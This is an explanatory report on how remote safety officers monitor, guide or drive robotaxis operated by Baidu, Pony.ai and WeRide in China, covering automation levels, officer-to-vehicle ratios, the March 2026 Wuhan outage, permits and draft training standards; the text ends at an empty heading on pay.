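# Remote safety operators and operator-to-vehicle ratios in Chinese robotaxi services

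## Background: driverless taxis in China and their remote staff

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software. In several Chinese cities, passengers can now order one through an app and ride with no company employee on board. Employees in an office watch the cars over mobile networks, help when one gets stuck and, at some companies, can steer it remotely. Chinese regulators call the person in this job a remote safety officer (远程安全员), someone outside the car who monitors it and must be able to act in an emergency.

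The number of cars per officer affects both safety and cost. An officer with three cars can look at each one every few seconds, while an officer with thirty relies largely on automatic alerts to know which one needs attention. Assigning more cars to each officer lowers wage costs, since 3,000 cars on the road at once need 1,000 officers on duty at three cars each but only 100 at thirty. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) set a limit of three cars per officer, while companies report having one officer for every 20 or 30 cars.

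### Automation levels

Engineers grade driving automation by how much of the driving the system does and by who has to respond when something goes wrong. The Standardization Administration of PRC's *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021), numbered GB/T 40429-2021, sets out China's national grades and took effect on 1 March 2022. Before then, carmakers described their systems in various ways, many of them misleading, according to CnEVPost's *China's definition of driving automation levels comes into effect* (2022).

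The standard has six levels, from 0 to 5. At Levels 0 to 2, the system only assists a human driver. From Level 3 upwards, it performs the whole "dynamic driving task", which means steering, accelerating, braking, and detecting and reacting to whatever is on the road. It does so only under the conditions its makers designed it for, which cover the roads, traffic, weather, light, and the state of the vehicle and the people in it.

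The upper three levels differ mainly in what happens when those conditions no longer hold or something breaks. At Level 3, "conditionally automated", the system requests help and a person must take over. At Level 4, "highly automated", the system may also request help, but nobody has to respond, because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. The standard's term for this is "minimal risk manoeuvre". At Level 5, "fully automated", the system can do all this wherever and whenever a car can be driven.

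Today's robotaxis belong at Level 4 because their makers design them to reach a safe stop without any human response. A driverless taxi that relied on a remote officer to rescue it would count as Level 3, because the standard allows the person who stands ready to take over at that level to be inside or outside the vehicle. Today's robotaxis fall short of Level 5 because they work only in places and conditions for which engineers have prepared them. A company entering a new city has to adapt its technology to the local roads, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The boundary drawn on a permit does not count against Level 5, because a note in the standard excludes purely commercial and regulatory limits from the test. The level has legal consequences because the transport ministry's guidelines set staffing by level.

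### Three kinds of remote work

Suppose a robotaxi stops because a road crew has coned off its lane and the only way past is across a solid line into the oncoming lane.

An officer who is *monitoring* sees the car's camera images, position and speed on a screen. The officer notices that the car has stopped but does not intervene. If the crew moves the cones a minute later, the car drives on by itself.

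In *remote assistance* the officer answers a question or suggests a path. The car's system might send a picture of the cones, and the officer confirms that the lane is closed and marks a route around them. The system still steers and brakes, and it must stop for an oncoming van even if the officer failed to notice it.

In *remote driving*, the officer steers, brakes and accelerates the car over a network link, usually from a remote cockpit (a workstation with screens, a steering wheel and pedals). The officer has to see obstacles such as a van on the video while driving, so a half-second delay matters a great deal, though it hardly matters when marking a route for a stationary car.

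The Chinese standard defines a "remote driver" broadly as anyone who is not in the driver's seat but can manipulate the vehicle in real time. This includes a person in an office across town, standing beside the car or sitting in the back of it. A "dispatcher" sends a Level 4 or Level 5 car out on a trip but does not drive it.

Level 4 does not require a company to offer remote driving. SAE International (2021), the engineering association whose automation levels closely resemble China's, notes that the makers of a Level 4 car may let a remote person take over when something fails, or may design the car to prevent this in order to reduce the risk of a crash. A car's automation level therefore does not show whether the company's staff can drive it remotely.

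### When nobody answers

If no officer responds to the car at the roadworks, it may wait where it is. If the system cannot continue the trip, it carries out the minimal risk manoeuvre. The Chinese standard requires a Level 4 system to do this when a request for help goes unanswered in any of four situations: the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, the driving system or another part of the vehicle has failed, the people on board are no longer in the state the design assumes, or a user has asked for a safe stop.

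SAE International defines the "safe" end state only as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. In its model case, the car switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help. But the definition also covers a car that brakes to a stop in its current lane. The outcome depends on what has failed and where.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads (Gioino, 2026). Police suspected a system failure and said they knew of no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stationary cars. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes one passenger whose car stopped on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. The passenger called customer service repeatedly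 and got no answer. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded, and a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours.

The authorities thought that the cars had probably gone into a Level 4 "minimal risk" response, according to ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026), a trade report from the following day. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University whom Wang interviewed, suspected that communication between the cars and Baidu's servers had broken down and thought the driving software was a less likely cause. Both explanations could be true, since a lost connection could have triggered the stops, but Baidu had not publicly explained the failure when Wang's article appeared. Zhu also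 said that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. If the connection was the problem, the same fault stopped the whole group of cars and cut them all off from the remote staff at once, a situation that an average number of cars per officer does not reflect.

### How to read a ratio

Chinese documents write staffing as a ratio of officers to cars, so 1:3 means one officer for three cars. The transport ministry's guidelines require a ratio of "no less than 1:3", which allows at most three cars per officer, so 1:2 complies but 1:4 does not. People often call 1:20 a "higher" ratio than 1:3 because each officer has more cars, although it is a smaller fraction.

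A ratio is also ambiguous unless it specifies which people and which cars it counts. For example, a company might own 300 robotaxis, keep 240 of them on the road day and night, and have 80 officers on duty in each of three eight-hour shifts. Its ratio of officers on duty to cars on the road would be 1:3. It would employ 240 officers, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave, so its ratio of officers employed to cars owned would be 1:1.25.

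The reported ratio can also dangerously understate how many cars each officer handles. If the company employed only 80 officers in total, it could compare them with its 240 active cars and still report 1:3. But with about 27 officers on each shift, each would be responsible for about nine cars. The ratio relevant to safety is officers on duty to cars on the road. The ministry's guidelines refer only to the ratio of remote safety officers to vehicles and do not specify which officers or vehicles to count.

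### The three operators

Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide are among the largest operators of autonomous fleets in China, according to The Express Tribune (2026). All three published third-quarter results in November 2026, but their figures are not fully comparable.

Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its quarterly filing in Hong Kong, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). In March the company had announced a fleet of more than 1,400 in *PONY AI Inc. Scales with 160% Robotaxi Revenues Growth YoY* (2026). According to a footnote there, that figure counts vehicles produced, which totalled 1,446 by 25 March. A car that has left the factory may still be waiting for a permit, and it needs no remote officer until it starts operating on the road.

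In November 2025, Pony.ai announced fully driverless operations in Beijing, Guangzhou and Shenzhen (EconoTimes, *China Expands Driverless Robotaxis and Medical Drone Routes*, 2026). It also serves Shanghai, where it has since added driverless cars in the Pudong district. Its service area in Guangzhou now exceeds 1,000 square kilometres. The company has started deploying in Hangzhou, Chongqing and the Hengqin area of Zhuhai.

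WeRide reported more than 2,300 robotaxis on 31 October 2026 in its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The same filing gives a figure of about 4,100 for all its Level 4 vehicles, including minibuses and street sweepers. Around 600 of the robotaxis are in the Middle East, and the company also runs services in Singapore and the canton of Zurich, according to *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). That leaves about 1,700 for China and the smaller foreign markets combined. WeRide's main Chinese city is Guangzhou, where it covers the Tianhe and Haizhu districts and the core of Huangpu. Huangpu has had a 24-hour driverless demonstration service since September 2025. Abroad, local partners pay for the cars and handle most of the operations, while WeRide supplies the technology and remote support, so its remote staff cannot be compared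 with its Chinese fleet alone.

Apollo Go's fleet is the hardest to estimate because Baidu publishes the distance its cars travel but not how many it has. 杨 (2026) reported in *百度Q3财报* that Apollo Go's cars covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, and that the service had reached 30 cities worldwide by October. That distance averages roughly 370,000 kilometres a day. If each car covers 200 to 300 kilometres a day, which is only a guess, that would take between 1,200 and 1,900 cars.

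The city count also needs care because the 30 cities include places such as London, where Apollo Go is still testing. A year earlier, Baidu (2025) reported that it ran without anyone at the wheel in every mainland city it served, including Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Wuhan, Chengdu, Chongqing, Haikou and Sanya. That description no longer clearly fits Wuhan, where Baidu stopped taking paid orders across the city after the March outage. 虎嗅网 reported that service later resumed in some areas, but in mid-November local officials described road tests in the city's economic development zone as preparation for a phased return to commercial pilots.

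### Permits and who grants them

A Chinese robotaxi company needs a series of permits, usually obtained city by city. After trials on a closed track, it proceeds through road testing; demonstration application, in which it carries passengers or goods on a trial basis; demonstration operation, a regular service that commonly charges fares under a pilot permit; and commercial operation. For the track trials, a draft standard from Beijing's market regulator (北京市市场监督管理局), *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分*, includes tests of minimal risk behaviour, human takeover and the link between car and cloud. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology controls which vehicles may enter the market, and it issued the 2021 trial rules on road testing and demonstration application together with the Ministry of Transport. Local transport departments issue the certificates that a taxi needs to carry paying passengers,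 and they may demand more than the national guidelines do. City governments decide whether and in which areas a company may replace the safety officer in the car with a remote one. Operators must also file their safety plans with the traffic police and the emergency management department. Charging fares, removing the person from the car, using more roads and adding vehicles may each require separate permission.

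The central government can also halt licensing for all companies. After the Wuhan outage, it suspended new autonomous vehicle licences nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*, and regulators told companies to inspect their own operations. The halt does not seem to have been total or permanent. Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026) reported that Shenzhen announced in June 2026 that it would let companies test and demonstrate fully driverless vehicles on public roads. In November, Pony.ai described the driverless cars it had added in Shanghai as newly licensed.

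## How remote staff intervene at Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide

Of the three companies, only Baidu presents remote driving as its normal way of rescuing a stuck robotaxi. Its staff can steer, brake and accelerate the car from an office. Pony.ai says its staff only guide its cars and cannot control them directly. WeRide calls its arrangement remote assistance, although an account published in October 2026 indicates that its staff can also move a car at walking pace in an emergency.

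How remote staff intervene affects how many cars one officer can look after. Driving a car remotely leaves the officer little attention for the others until that car is running by itself again. An officer who only sends a car a new route can turn to the next one as soon as it sets off.

Baidu has published the most about its procedure, so an intervention is easiest to follow in one of its cars.

### How a car calls for help

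Baidu presented its "5G Remote Driving Service" at its annual technology conference in September 2020. In a Beijing park, Li Zhenyu, the head of its driving division, showed a television presenter a car with no safety driver on board. Baidu (2020) described the remote service as a backup for "exceptional emergencies", with the software handling nearly everything else.

The car's software can trigger a request for help. *Baidu unveils latest developments in autonomous driving*, Mary's report on the event for the trade site Gasgoo, gives temporary traffic restrictions as an example of what the software could not handle. At the coned-off lane described earlier, the software would find no permitted way forward and switch the car to what Baidu calls "parallel driving mode", which brings in a remote driver.

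In 2020, passengers could also start the process by pressing a button on the car's screen. Electronic Design's *Autonomous Driving Demo Uses Just a 5G Remote Backup Driver* describes the same button and says a remote driver then takes over the vehicle. An officer who sees on a screen that a car has stopped can also step in without waiting for a request.

The passenger's button may work differently now. *Comparing Robotaxis*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith's comparison of Baidu's service with that of the American company Waymo, describes rides in Wuhan in early 2025. The car's support button offered "SOS" and general support. General support answered after several seconds, but Smith did not try SOS, so he did not learn whether it reaches a remote driver. The passenger stranded on Wuhan's Third Ring Road in March 2026 got off the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. That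 suggests SOS can reach someone able to move the car, though not necessarily by driving it.

### Finding a free officer

Baidu also sells remote driving as a product called 云代驾, roughly "cloud chauffeur". It includes remote cockpits, a computing and communications module for the car, and licences for the cloud software that links the two. On its product page, Baidu Apollo describes four ways to connect an officer to a car.

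In the basic version, the officer, whom Baidu calls a "cloud pilot", watches several cars on a screen and selects one, which opens the controls for that car alone. Baidu recommends this method for cars that are blocked or have a fault. At the roadworks, the officer would notice that one car had not moved, select it and drive it around the cones.

In the advanced version, the officer links the cockpit to a particular car and controls it live. Baidu recommends this for blocked cars too, and for "risk response", which presumably means cases where a collision could follow if nobody acts. The cockpit may follow the car before the officer takes over, since the function is called 同步驾驶 ("synchronised driving"), but Baidu does not explain how it works.

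The remaining two methods handle requests from many cars at once. Cloud software collects requests from the whole fleet and distributes them among the cockpits. When many cars are blocked or faulty, it sends each request to an idle cockpit. For large-scale risks, it follows a set plan that assigns requests to particular cockpits, each with a designated person to respond. Assigning people in advance would make sense for risky cases because a car in danger can't wait for the next free officer, as a blocked car often can.

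Better distribution does not add officers, however. If twelve cars need help and only four cockpits are idle, eight cars have to wait. Baidu Apollo promises to allocate cockpits efficiently but gives no waiting times. The page advertises a product, so it describes what Baidu can supply but not which of the four methods Apollo Go uses in its own control rooms.

### What the officer sees

Baidu Apollo's product page does not describe the cockpit screens in detail, but a system developed by engineers at the Chinese carmaker FAW gives an idea of the information a remote driver receives. *Design and Implementation of Cloud-Controlled Remote Driving System*, by Gao, Lü and colleagues, describes how the system sends the remote driver video over a 5G network, along with the car's speed, gear, position and tyre pressure. The team tested it on a real vehicle. FAW also built the Hongqi cars that Baidu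 was testing in 2020, but the paper covers FAW's own system, and Baidu's cockpit may differ.

A planned Chinese standard for remote officers relies on similar information. *自动驾驶出租汽车示范应用远程安全员操作规范编制说明* (2025), drafting notes from the transport ministry's research institute (交通运输部科学研究院), explains that officers would confirm a car's condition from its dashboard readings, video and automatic self-checks. The self-checks cover items such as tyre pressure, the battery, the driving recorder and cabin equipment. Any warning would appear on a display in the car or on the officer's console.

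An officer needs the video to see the cones, the solid line and any van coming the other way, and to judge whether there is room to pass. The officer also needs tyre pressure readings and fault warnings to decide whether the car should move at all. If a tyre is flat, it may be safer to leave the car where it is and send a field crew.

### Taking over and handing back

According to Smith, once the officer is connected, they drive with vehicle-like controls. The car's cameras send a picture to the office, the officer reacts to it, and the steering and braking commands travel back to the car. Any delay along the way means the officer is reacting to an older picture. At 36 kilometres an hour, a delay of a tenth of a second puts the car one metre ahead of where the screen shows it.

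In *Demo*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues demonstrated remote driving of a real car over 5G. They stress that it needs a network with both very low latency (delay) and high reliability. A connection that is fast on average can still be dangerous if it freezes for a second while the car is crossing a junction.

Baidu Apollo advertises "millisecond-level" access to its cars but gives no measured figure. The phrase seems to refer to how quickly an officer can connect to a car, not to the video and control delay once the officer is driving. Neither the product page nor the 2020 announcement gives a top speed for remote driving.

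Both also leave open whether the car's own collision avoidance stays on while an officer has control. If it does, the car could brake for a van the officer had not noticed. Otherwise, the officer is the only protection against a collision, and any video delay becomes more serious.

The least documented step is the return of control to the software. The officer presumably has to drive the car past the cones and back into an ordinary lane before the software can resume. Baidu does not explain whether the officer decides when to hand back control or the software must first confirm that it can continue. Remote assistance requires no such handover because the software never stops driving.

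Engineers can use interventions to improve the software. In Sixth Tone's article *On the Go*, Wang Juan, an Apollo Go safety operator who works in test cars in Wuhan, says that every takeover is sent to the programmers as data so that the system learns to handle such situations more like an experienced driver. The planned standard would also require remote officers to record and report problems and emergencies.

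### When the connection fails

Mary reports that when the 5G network was unstable or unavailable, the remote centre for Baidu's 2020 service could send the car a defined route, which the car then followed by itself. A route contains far less data than live video, so it can be sent over a much poorer connection. This is remote assistance, because the software does the driving. Baidu therefore demonstrated both remote assistance and remote driving in 2020, even though it named the service after remote driving.

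Baidu Apollo says its product continuously monitors the cockpit, the network and the car, and responds according to how serious a fault or risk is, but the company does not list the responses. If the connection is lost completely, remote staff can neither drive the car nor send it a new route, so the car's software has to bring it to a safe stop.

The timing of a connection failure also matters. An officer might lose the connection while steering the car across the solid line at the roadworks. The car would then be partly in the oncoming lane, and the software would have to take over in a situation it could not resolve a minute earlier. If the officer had only sent a route, the software would already be in control and could finish the manoeuvre or pull back.

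Smith did not know what an Apollo Go car would do if a remote driver failed to respond. Smith reasons that if the car waited in an unreasonably dangerous position, it would arguably be Level 3 rather than Level 4.

The Wuhan outage of March 2026 provided some evidence on this point. If a lost connection was the cause, as experts cited by Internet Info Agency (2026) also thought likely, the cars stopped without human help, but some stopped in the main lanes of an expressway. Whether that counts as a "minimal risk" outcome depends on how strictly one reads the term. Smith complains that the concept has become "rather hopelessly confused".

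Passengers in Wuhan also reported that the app still showed their trips as running normally. If the officers' screens used the same data, the officers may not have known at first which cars needed help. Each of Baidu's four ways of connecting an officer to a car depends on either accurate fleet data or a request getting through.

### Remote driving on the streets of Wuhan

Smith's account comes closer to showing how Baidu runs its taxi service from day to day than the demonstration or the product page does. Smith writes that when the software needs help, a remote driver in Baidu's Wuhan support centre steers, brakes and accelerates the car, whereas Waymo's remote staff only advise its software.

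Smith based that description on the rides and on public information, not on an inspection of the support centre, and deliberately left out anything learned privately from developers. Smith could not tell from the passenger seat whether anyone had driven the car remotely.

Several episodes made Smith suspect remote driving. On a congested motorway, the robotaxi got stuck between two streams of merging traffic until, Smith believes, a remote driver rescued it. In the parts of the trips that seemed to involve remote driving, the car behaved more assertively while the steering wheel turned more gradually. Most of the time it drove like a cautious person, and it sometimes hesitated where many human drivers would have gone ahead. The change of style in difficult traffic is consistent with a person taking over, but the software could also behave differently when merging. The rides support what Baidu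 has described but would not prove it alone.

Sixth Tone reports that some of Apollo Go's safety operators sit in cars during tests, while others work remotely and monitor all the robotaxis in service in real time. The operators' duties include issuing remote commands when necessary to avoid obstacles or accidents. "Commands" could cover both steering a car and sending it a route, so the article doesn't make clear how staff usually intervene.

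How often remote staff intervene is unknown. In 2020 Baidu called the situations that require human intervention "rare" and argued that one operator could therefore manage several cars, but it didn't say how often they occurred. The software has changed a great deal since, so that description is weak evidence of the present rate. Baidu's cars had then driven just over six million kilometres in total, and its Apollo Go cars covered more than five times that distance in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Even if interventions are now rarer, a fleet driving that much could still need many of them every day.

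### Pony.ai's remote guidance

Pony.ai's remote assistants monitor its cars and guide them "without any direct control over the vehicle", according to its annual report for 2025, published in Hong Kong as Pony AI's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026). The company contrasts them with "remote safety drivers", who take control of a car from time to time. Pony.ai's driving software, which it calls the Virtual Driver, makes all driving decisions and carries out acceleration, braking and lane changes.

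Each assistant works at a station with several screens and oversees multiple cars at once. According to Pony.ai, assistants step in only in extreme situations, such as temporary road closures and severe congestion. They can then reroute a car or have it pull over. If cones blocked a lane, for example, a Pony.ai assistant might send the car back by another street. The software would determine how and when to turn around safely, and would still brake for other traffic.

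This kind of guidance can work over a slow connection, but only if the car can carry out the advice. If the car is too damaged to drive, or its software cannot find a way through that a person could see at once, someone has to go to the car.

Pony AI also presents the method as a defence against hacking, because relying less on remote control gives intruders fewer ways in. The argument is reasonable for attacks that try to take over the steering or brakes. It is weaker for attacks on the guidance channel, since an intruder with access to it might still be able to send cars the wrong way or make many of them pull over at once.

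When something breaks in a Pony.ai car, the main protection comes from onboard systems rather than remote staff. A "degraded safe mode" lets a faulty car drive on to a safe place. If the fault is too serious for that, a "minimal risk condition mode" stops the car in its lane without a collision. Both modes run on backup sensors and computers that are physically separate from each other. The company describes these modes as responses to vehicle faults and does not say what a car does when it only loses contact with remote staff.

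The annual report is good evidence of how Pony.ai says it operates, because it is a formal filing with the US securities regulator and a false statement about something so central to the business could have legal consequences. But it is the company's own description, and part of its purpose is to convince investors that the service needs few people. The wording also leaves a little room for doubt, as the passage on hacking refers to "reduced reliance on remote control" and does not state that the company has no such capability. It would be wrong to assume from the available evidence that Pony.ai's staff routinely drive its cars remotely, but the evidence does not rule out a rarely used function for exceptional cases.

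### WeRide's emergency console

WeRide has explained much less. In its annual report for 2025, the description of the robotaxi business covers the vehicles, the business model and the fees for operational and technical support, but not what happens when a robotaxi needs human help. The company does mention remote assistance for its driverless minibuses. Transport operators who buy the minibuses can also pay for this service when they need it, usually under an annual contract.

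In its results announcement for the same year, WeRide says that upgrading the "remote assistance system" for its Chinese robotaxis allowed each person to support more cars. Part of the improvement came from GENESIS, its simulation software, which creates rare and difficult traffic situations for engineers to train the driving system on. A car trained to handle an unusual obstacle needs less help when it meets one. The announcement doesn't describe what staff do when a car still needs help.

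*WeRide in Guangzhou* (Herger, 2026), a blog post with photographs from visits to the company, describes the console at WeRide's headquarters as a monitoring system that staff do not use for remote control except in an emergency. According to the post, staff can then use the console briefly to manoeuvre a car out of a difficult situation, at no more than 5 kilometres an hour.

The claim that WeRide does not use the system for remote control is true only of its normal use, because manoeuvring a car from a console is remote driving, however slow or brief. The limit of 5 kilometres an hour makes this exception much safer than remote driving in traffic. At that speed, a car moves about 70 centimetres in half a second, compared with five metres at 36 kilometres an hour. Staff could use the function to edge past a badly parked van or clear a junction, but covering a kilometre would take about 12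 minutes.

Herger's post is a second-hand account based on the visits and photographs of Fabian Vihl, who organises business trips and toured the headquarters with a delegation in September 2026. Herger does not say who gave the speed limit figure. It is precise enough that it may well have come from a WeRide employee, but the company's filings do not confirm it. It is also unclear whether the limit applies to the whole fleet or only to the system the visitors saw. WeRide supplies remote support in several countries, and its staff may have different powers in each.

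### Permit requirements and daily work

According to WeRide's annual report, China's 2021 national rules on road testing require a company to monitor its test cars remotely in real time. The company must also be able to record, analyse and replay what happens on the road, and must protect the cars and the monitoring platform from network attacks. None of these requirements obliges the company to be able to drive the cars remotely.

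Local authorities can ask for more. Pony.ai writes that these authorities consider the quality of a company's "remote control / assistance capabilities" when they decide on permits, along with accident rates, critical interventions and contingency plans. Remote control and remote assistance are quite different methods, and the phrase does not make clear whether every city accepts guidance alone. Shanghai requires remote control, and Pony.ai holds driverless permits there. The company's description of its assistants' work would be compatible with such a rule if it has a remote-control function that staff do not normally use, but its annual report does not make clear whether it does.

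The planned standard for remote officers goes further towards remote driving. According to 交通运输部科学研究院, it would define a "remote driving console" as the device an officer uses to monitor and control a car. If something unusual happened, the officer would report it and then, depending on its severity, take over manually, pull the car over or work with a field crew. After a crash, the officer would have to stop the car in the least risky way, while customer service staff reassured the passengers.

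The make-up of the drafting group may help explain this emphasis. It included 萝卜运力（北京）科技有限公司, a company in Baidu's Apollo Go business, whereas the drafters only surveyed Pony.ai and WeRide. The drafters acknowledged that operating practices varied between companies and said they wanted requirements that all could share. An industry association commissioned the standard, so it would not have the force of a government regulation. The standard is better evidence of what a group of officials and companies thought the job should include in early 2025 than of what officers at Pony.ai or WeRide actually do.

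A company's equipment is limited evidence of how its remote staff intervene. A console with a steering wheel shows that remote driving is possible, but not that officers use it every day, and a company with an office full of ordinary screens may still have a driving console elsewhere. Records of each intervention's cause, duration and method would be much more informative, but none of the three companies provides them in the documents discussed above.

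| Company | What remote staff can do | Strength of the evidence | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Monitor cars, drive them with vehicle-like controls, and send a route when the connection is weak | Strong for the ability to drive, which Baidu and Baidu Apollo both describe. Smith reports its use in Wuhan but could not confirm it on any particular ride. The route function comes from Mary's account of the 2020 event. | Network delay, top speed under remote control, number of interventions, waiting times, and how the software resumes driving |
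| Pony.ai | Monitor cars and guide them, for example by rerouting them or having them pull over, without direct control | Fairly strong for normal work, because Pony AI states it clearly in a formal filing, but without outside confirmation | Whether a remote-control function exists for emergencies or permits, number of interventions, and what a car does when it loses contact |
| WeRide | Monitor cars, assist them in ways the company does not specify, and apparently move them briefly at up to 5 km/h in an emergency | Moderate for remote assistance, which WeRide mentions but does not explain. Weak for low-speed driving, which rests on Herger's second-hand account. | What assistance consists of, number of interventions, and whether the speed limit applies to all cars and countries |

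## The remote safety officer: training, duties and responsibility

The planned standard for remote safety officers also contains the fullest description of their working day. The China Communications and Transportation Association (中国交通运输协会), an industry body, approved the project in August 2024. The China Academy of Transportation Sciences (交通运输部科学研究院) led the drafting, working with companies belonging to Baidu and the ride-hailing firm Didi, a centre run by Wuhan's transport bureau, a transport agency in Shandong and a company that manages vehicle tests in Wuhan. An employee of the Baidu company was responsible for the chapter on what officers do on duty, so that chapter may resemble Baidu's own practice.

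The drafters planned a month of public comment from late January 2025, an expert review in April and a final version in May. It is unclear whether the association published the final version. The procedure described here is therefore the one proposed in the January 2025 draft, and it covers only the demonstration application stage.

The drafters saw that the national guidelines allowed companies to use remote officers, but the industry had no common procedure for them. Taxi drivers had detailed procedures, but these assumed a driver in the car, and the companies' in-house rules were incomplete. The drafters drew on existing standards for drivers of taxis, buses and metro trains.

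### A shift at the console

An officer's shift would begin with an alcohol test. The officer would then check that the console was complete and that its hardware and software worked. Next, the officer would check the network connections of the console, the car and the operations platform, the system through which officers report problems and receive instructions. The officer would report any fault to the platform.

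Finally, before starting, the officer looks for warnings from the car's self-checks and asks for a different car if there are any. This is quick, but it catches only what the sensors and cameras can detect, while a taxi driver walking round the car might also notice a loose bumper. The time needed also grows with the number of cars. At one minute per car, an officer would need three minutes to check three cars and half an hour to check thirty.

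During normal service, the officer watches the car and its surroundings. An officer who feels unwell must report it so that a colleague can take over. When one officer takes over a car from another, the new officer must confirm its condition again. The drafting notes contain no mention of a briefing from the previous officer, although it would help the new officer to know, for example, if the car had already stopped twice that morning for no obvious reason.

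The officer's response to an incident depends on how serious it is, but the notes do not include a way to grade seriousness. That decision is left to the final text or to each company, and it is the hardest one because an officer has only seconds to judge whether a stopped car is a nuisance or a danger.

At the end of the shift, the officer checks the console, network and car again, reports the results and waits for the platform to confirm them before leaving. An officer who has to leave early also needs confirmation, presumably so that no car is left unwatched.

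### Field staff and customer service

A remote safety officer cannot put out a warning triangle or give first aid. The planned standard therefore provides for "grid safety officers" (网格安全员), who help the remote officer deal with incidents and accidents. Judging by their name, each probably covers one part of the city.

In September 2025, the China Road Traffic Safety Association published *智能网联汽车运行安全保障人员能力要求与培训考核规范* (2025), a standard for training and testing safety staff. It describes a very similar job, that of the "on-site safety officer", who goes to a car within a designated area after a fault, a danger warning or a crash. On-site officers must be able to drive the car, switch it between automated and manual modes, and diagnose common faults, so they can move a car that remote staff cannot.

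If a robotaxi hit a cyclist, the remote officer would, under the planned standard, stop the car, report the crash to the platform and leave customer service staff to reassure the passengers. The officer would then support the grid safety officer and the traffic police, following steps that depend on whether the crash caused only damage, an injury or a death. It is unclear from the notes who would call an ambulance, but the China Road Traffic Safety Association's training for remote officers includes calling for rescue.

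Under Shanghai's undated draft rules, *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, a driverless car that develops a fault would have to enter a minimal risk mode immediately, and the remote officer would have to make sure the car is safe. If the car cannot move, the company would have to get field staff to it within two hours of the fault.

Shanghai's two-hour deadline is a long time for a passenger to wait in a live traffic lane. The passenger stranded on Wuhan's Third Ring Road in March 2026 completed the whole trip in slightly less than two hours, so a company could have met the deadline without sending anyone before the trip ended. Meeting the deadline for one car is also little evidence that a company could handle a mass failure, because a field team that can reach one car in twenty minutes may need many hours to reach a hundred.

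Shanghai's draft rules require the company to stop the activity concerned after a crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag. The company must send the authorities the basic facts within 24 hours and an analysis within five days.

### Qualifications and training

Shanghai's draft rules require a remote safety officer to have a suitable driving licence, at least three years' driving experience and knowledge of the roads in the test area. The officer must have a clean record, be below retirement age and have a contract with the company. Remote officers also need skill with the remote platform and experience of operating an automated driving system remotely, experience that a new recruit could presumably get only in training.

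Shanghai's draft taxi regulation, published in *上海：拟依法有序推动自动驾驶技术在出租汽车行业的应用* (财联社, 2026), sets similar conditions for ordinary taxi drivers. They too need three years' experience and must not have reached the maximum 12 penalty points in any of the last three scoring periods. They must also pass a professional exam and have no record of violent crime. The draft rules for automated cars do not mention violent crime, which makes some sense because a remote safety officer never meets the passengers. However, once a robotaxi service reaches demonstration operation, its safety officers also need a transport-industry qualification. If that means the taxi driver's certificate, the same background check would apply.

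When Shanghai issued a new batch of demonstration-operation permits in July 2025, the recipients, including Pony.ai and a Baidu company, had to provide safety officers who had passed training and an assessment, according to 王 (2025) in *2025世界人工智能大会:AI加速赋能,共绘未来交通新图景*.

Two published industry standards give more detail about what such training could involve. One is from the China Road Traffic Safety Association, and the other, *自动驾驶车辆道路测试与示范应用安全员技能素质要求和评价方法 第1部分* (2023), is from C-ITS, an intelligent-transport industry alliance. Baidu's driving business helped draft both.

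| Requirement for remote officers | Shanghai's draft rules | C-ITS, 2023 | China Road Traffic Safety Association, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving experience | Three years | Three years | Three years |
| Driving record | No 12-point total in the last three scoring periods, no serious offence in the past year, no drink- or drug-driving, no responsibility for a fatal or serious-injury crash | Much the same | No specific conditions |
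| Training | Proof of training on the remote platform | At least 72 class hours before starting and 20 a year afterwards | Mainly on the remote platform, with no minimum hours |
| Pass mark | None given | 90 out of 100 for theory, 80 out of 100 for practice | 90 out of 100 for theory, with practical skills assessed one by one |
| Driving the car remotely | Must be able to control it promptly in an emergency | Must be able to take over and control it | Practical training in manual takeover is optional |

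A weakness of the C-ITS exam is that a candidate could pass the practical test without scoring any points for remote operation. General driving ability and information handling are worth 40 points each, remote operation is worth 20, and the pass mark is 80. Few candidates would get full marks on the first two parts and none on the third, but the standard sets no separate minimum for remote operation, the skill that distinguishes this job from an ordinary driver's.

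The theory test is better suited to remote work. Network security and communication risks make up 30% of the questions for remote officers, while the test for in-car officers has no questions on them. Remote officers also have to know what to do when the connection is delayed or the car responds abnormally.

The China Road Traffic Safety Association moved away from remote driving in its 2025 revision. It dropped the term "remote driving console" and introduced a "remote safety assurance platform", which can monitor cars, send them instructions and control them. Remote officers still have to recognise hazards, handle emergencies and learn the theory of taking over a car, but they don't have to practise doing so or show that they can overtake and reverse. Emergency response makes up 40% of their theory test.

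The association does not explain the change. It would suit a company such as Pony.ai, which relies on remote guidance. But officers at a company that rescues cars by remote driving most need the optional part of the training. Shanghai's draft would still require officers to be able to control the car, so one trained only to the 2025 minimum might not be ready to work there.

Baidu claimed in 2020 that its remote drivers received 1,000 hours of training. That is about six months of full-time work, far more than any of these minimums. Baidu made the claim while presenting a new service, and officers hired since then may not all have had as much training.

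### Pay and working conditions

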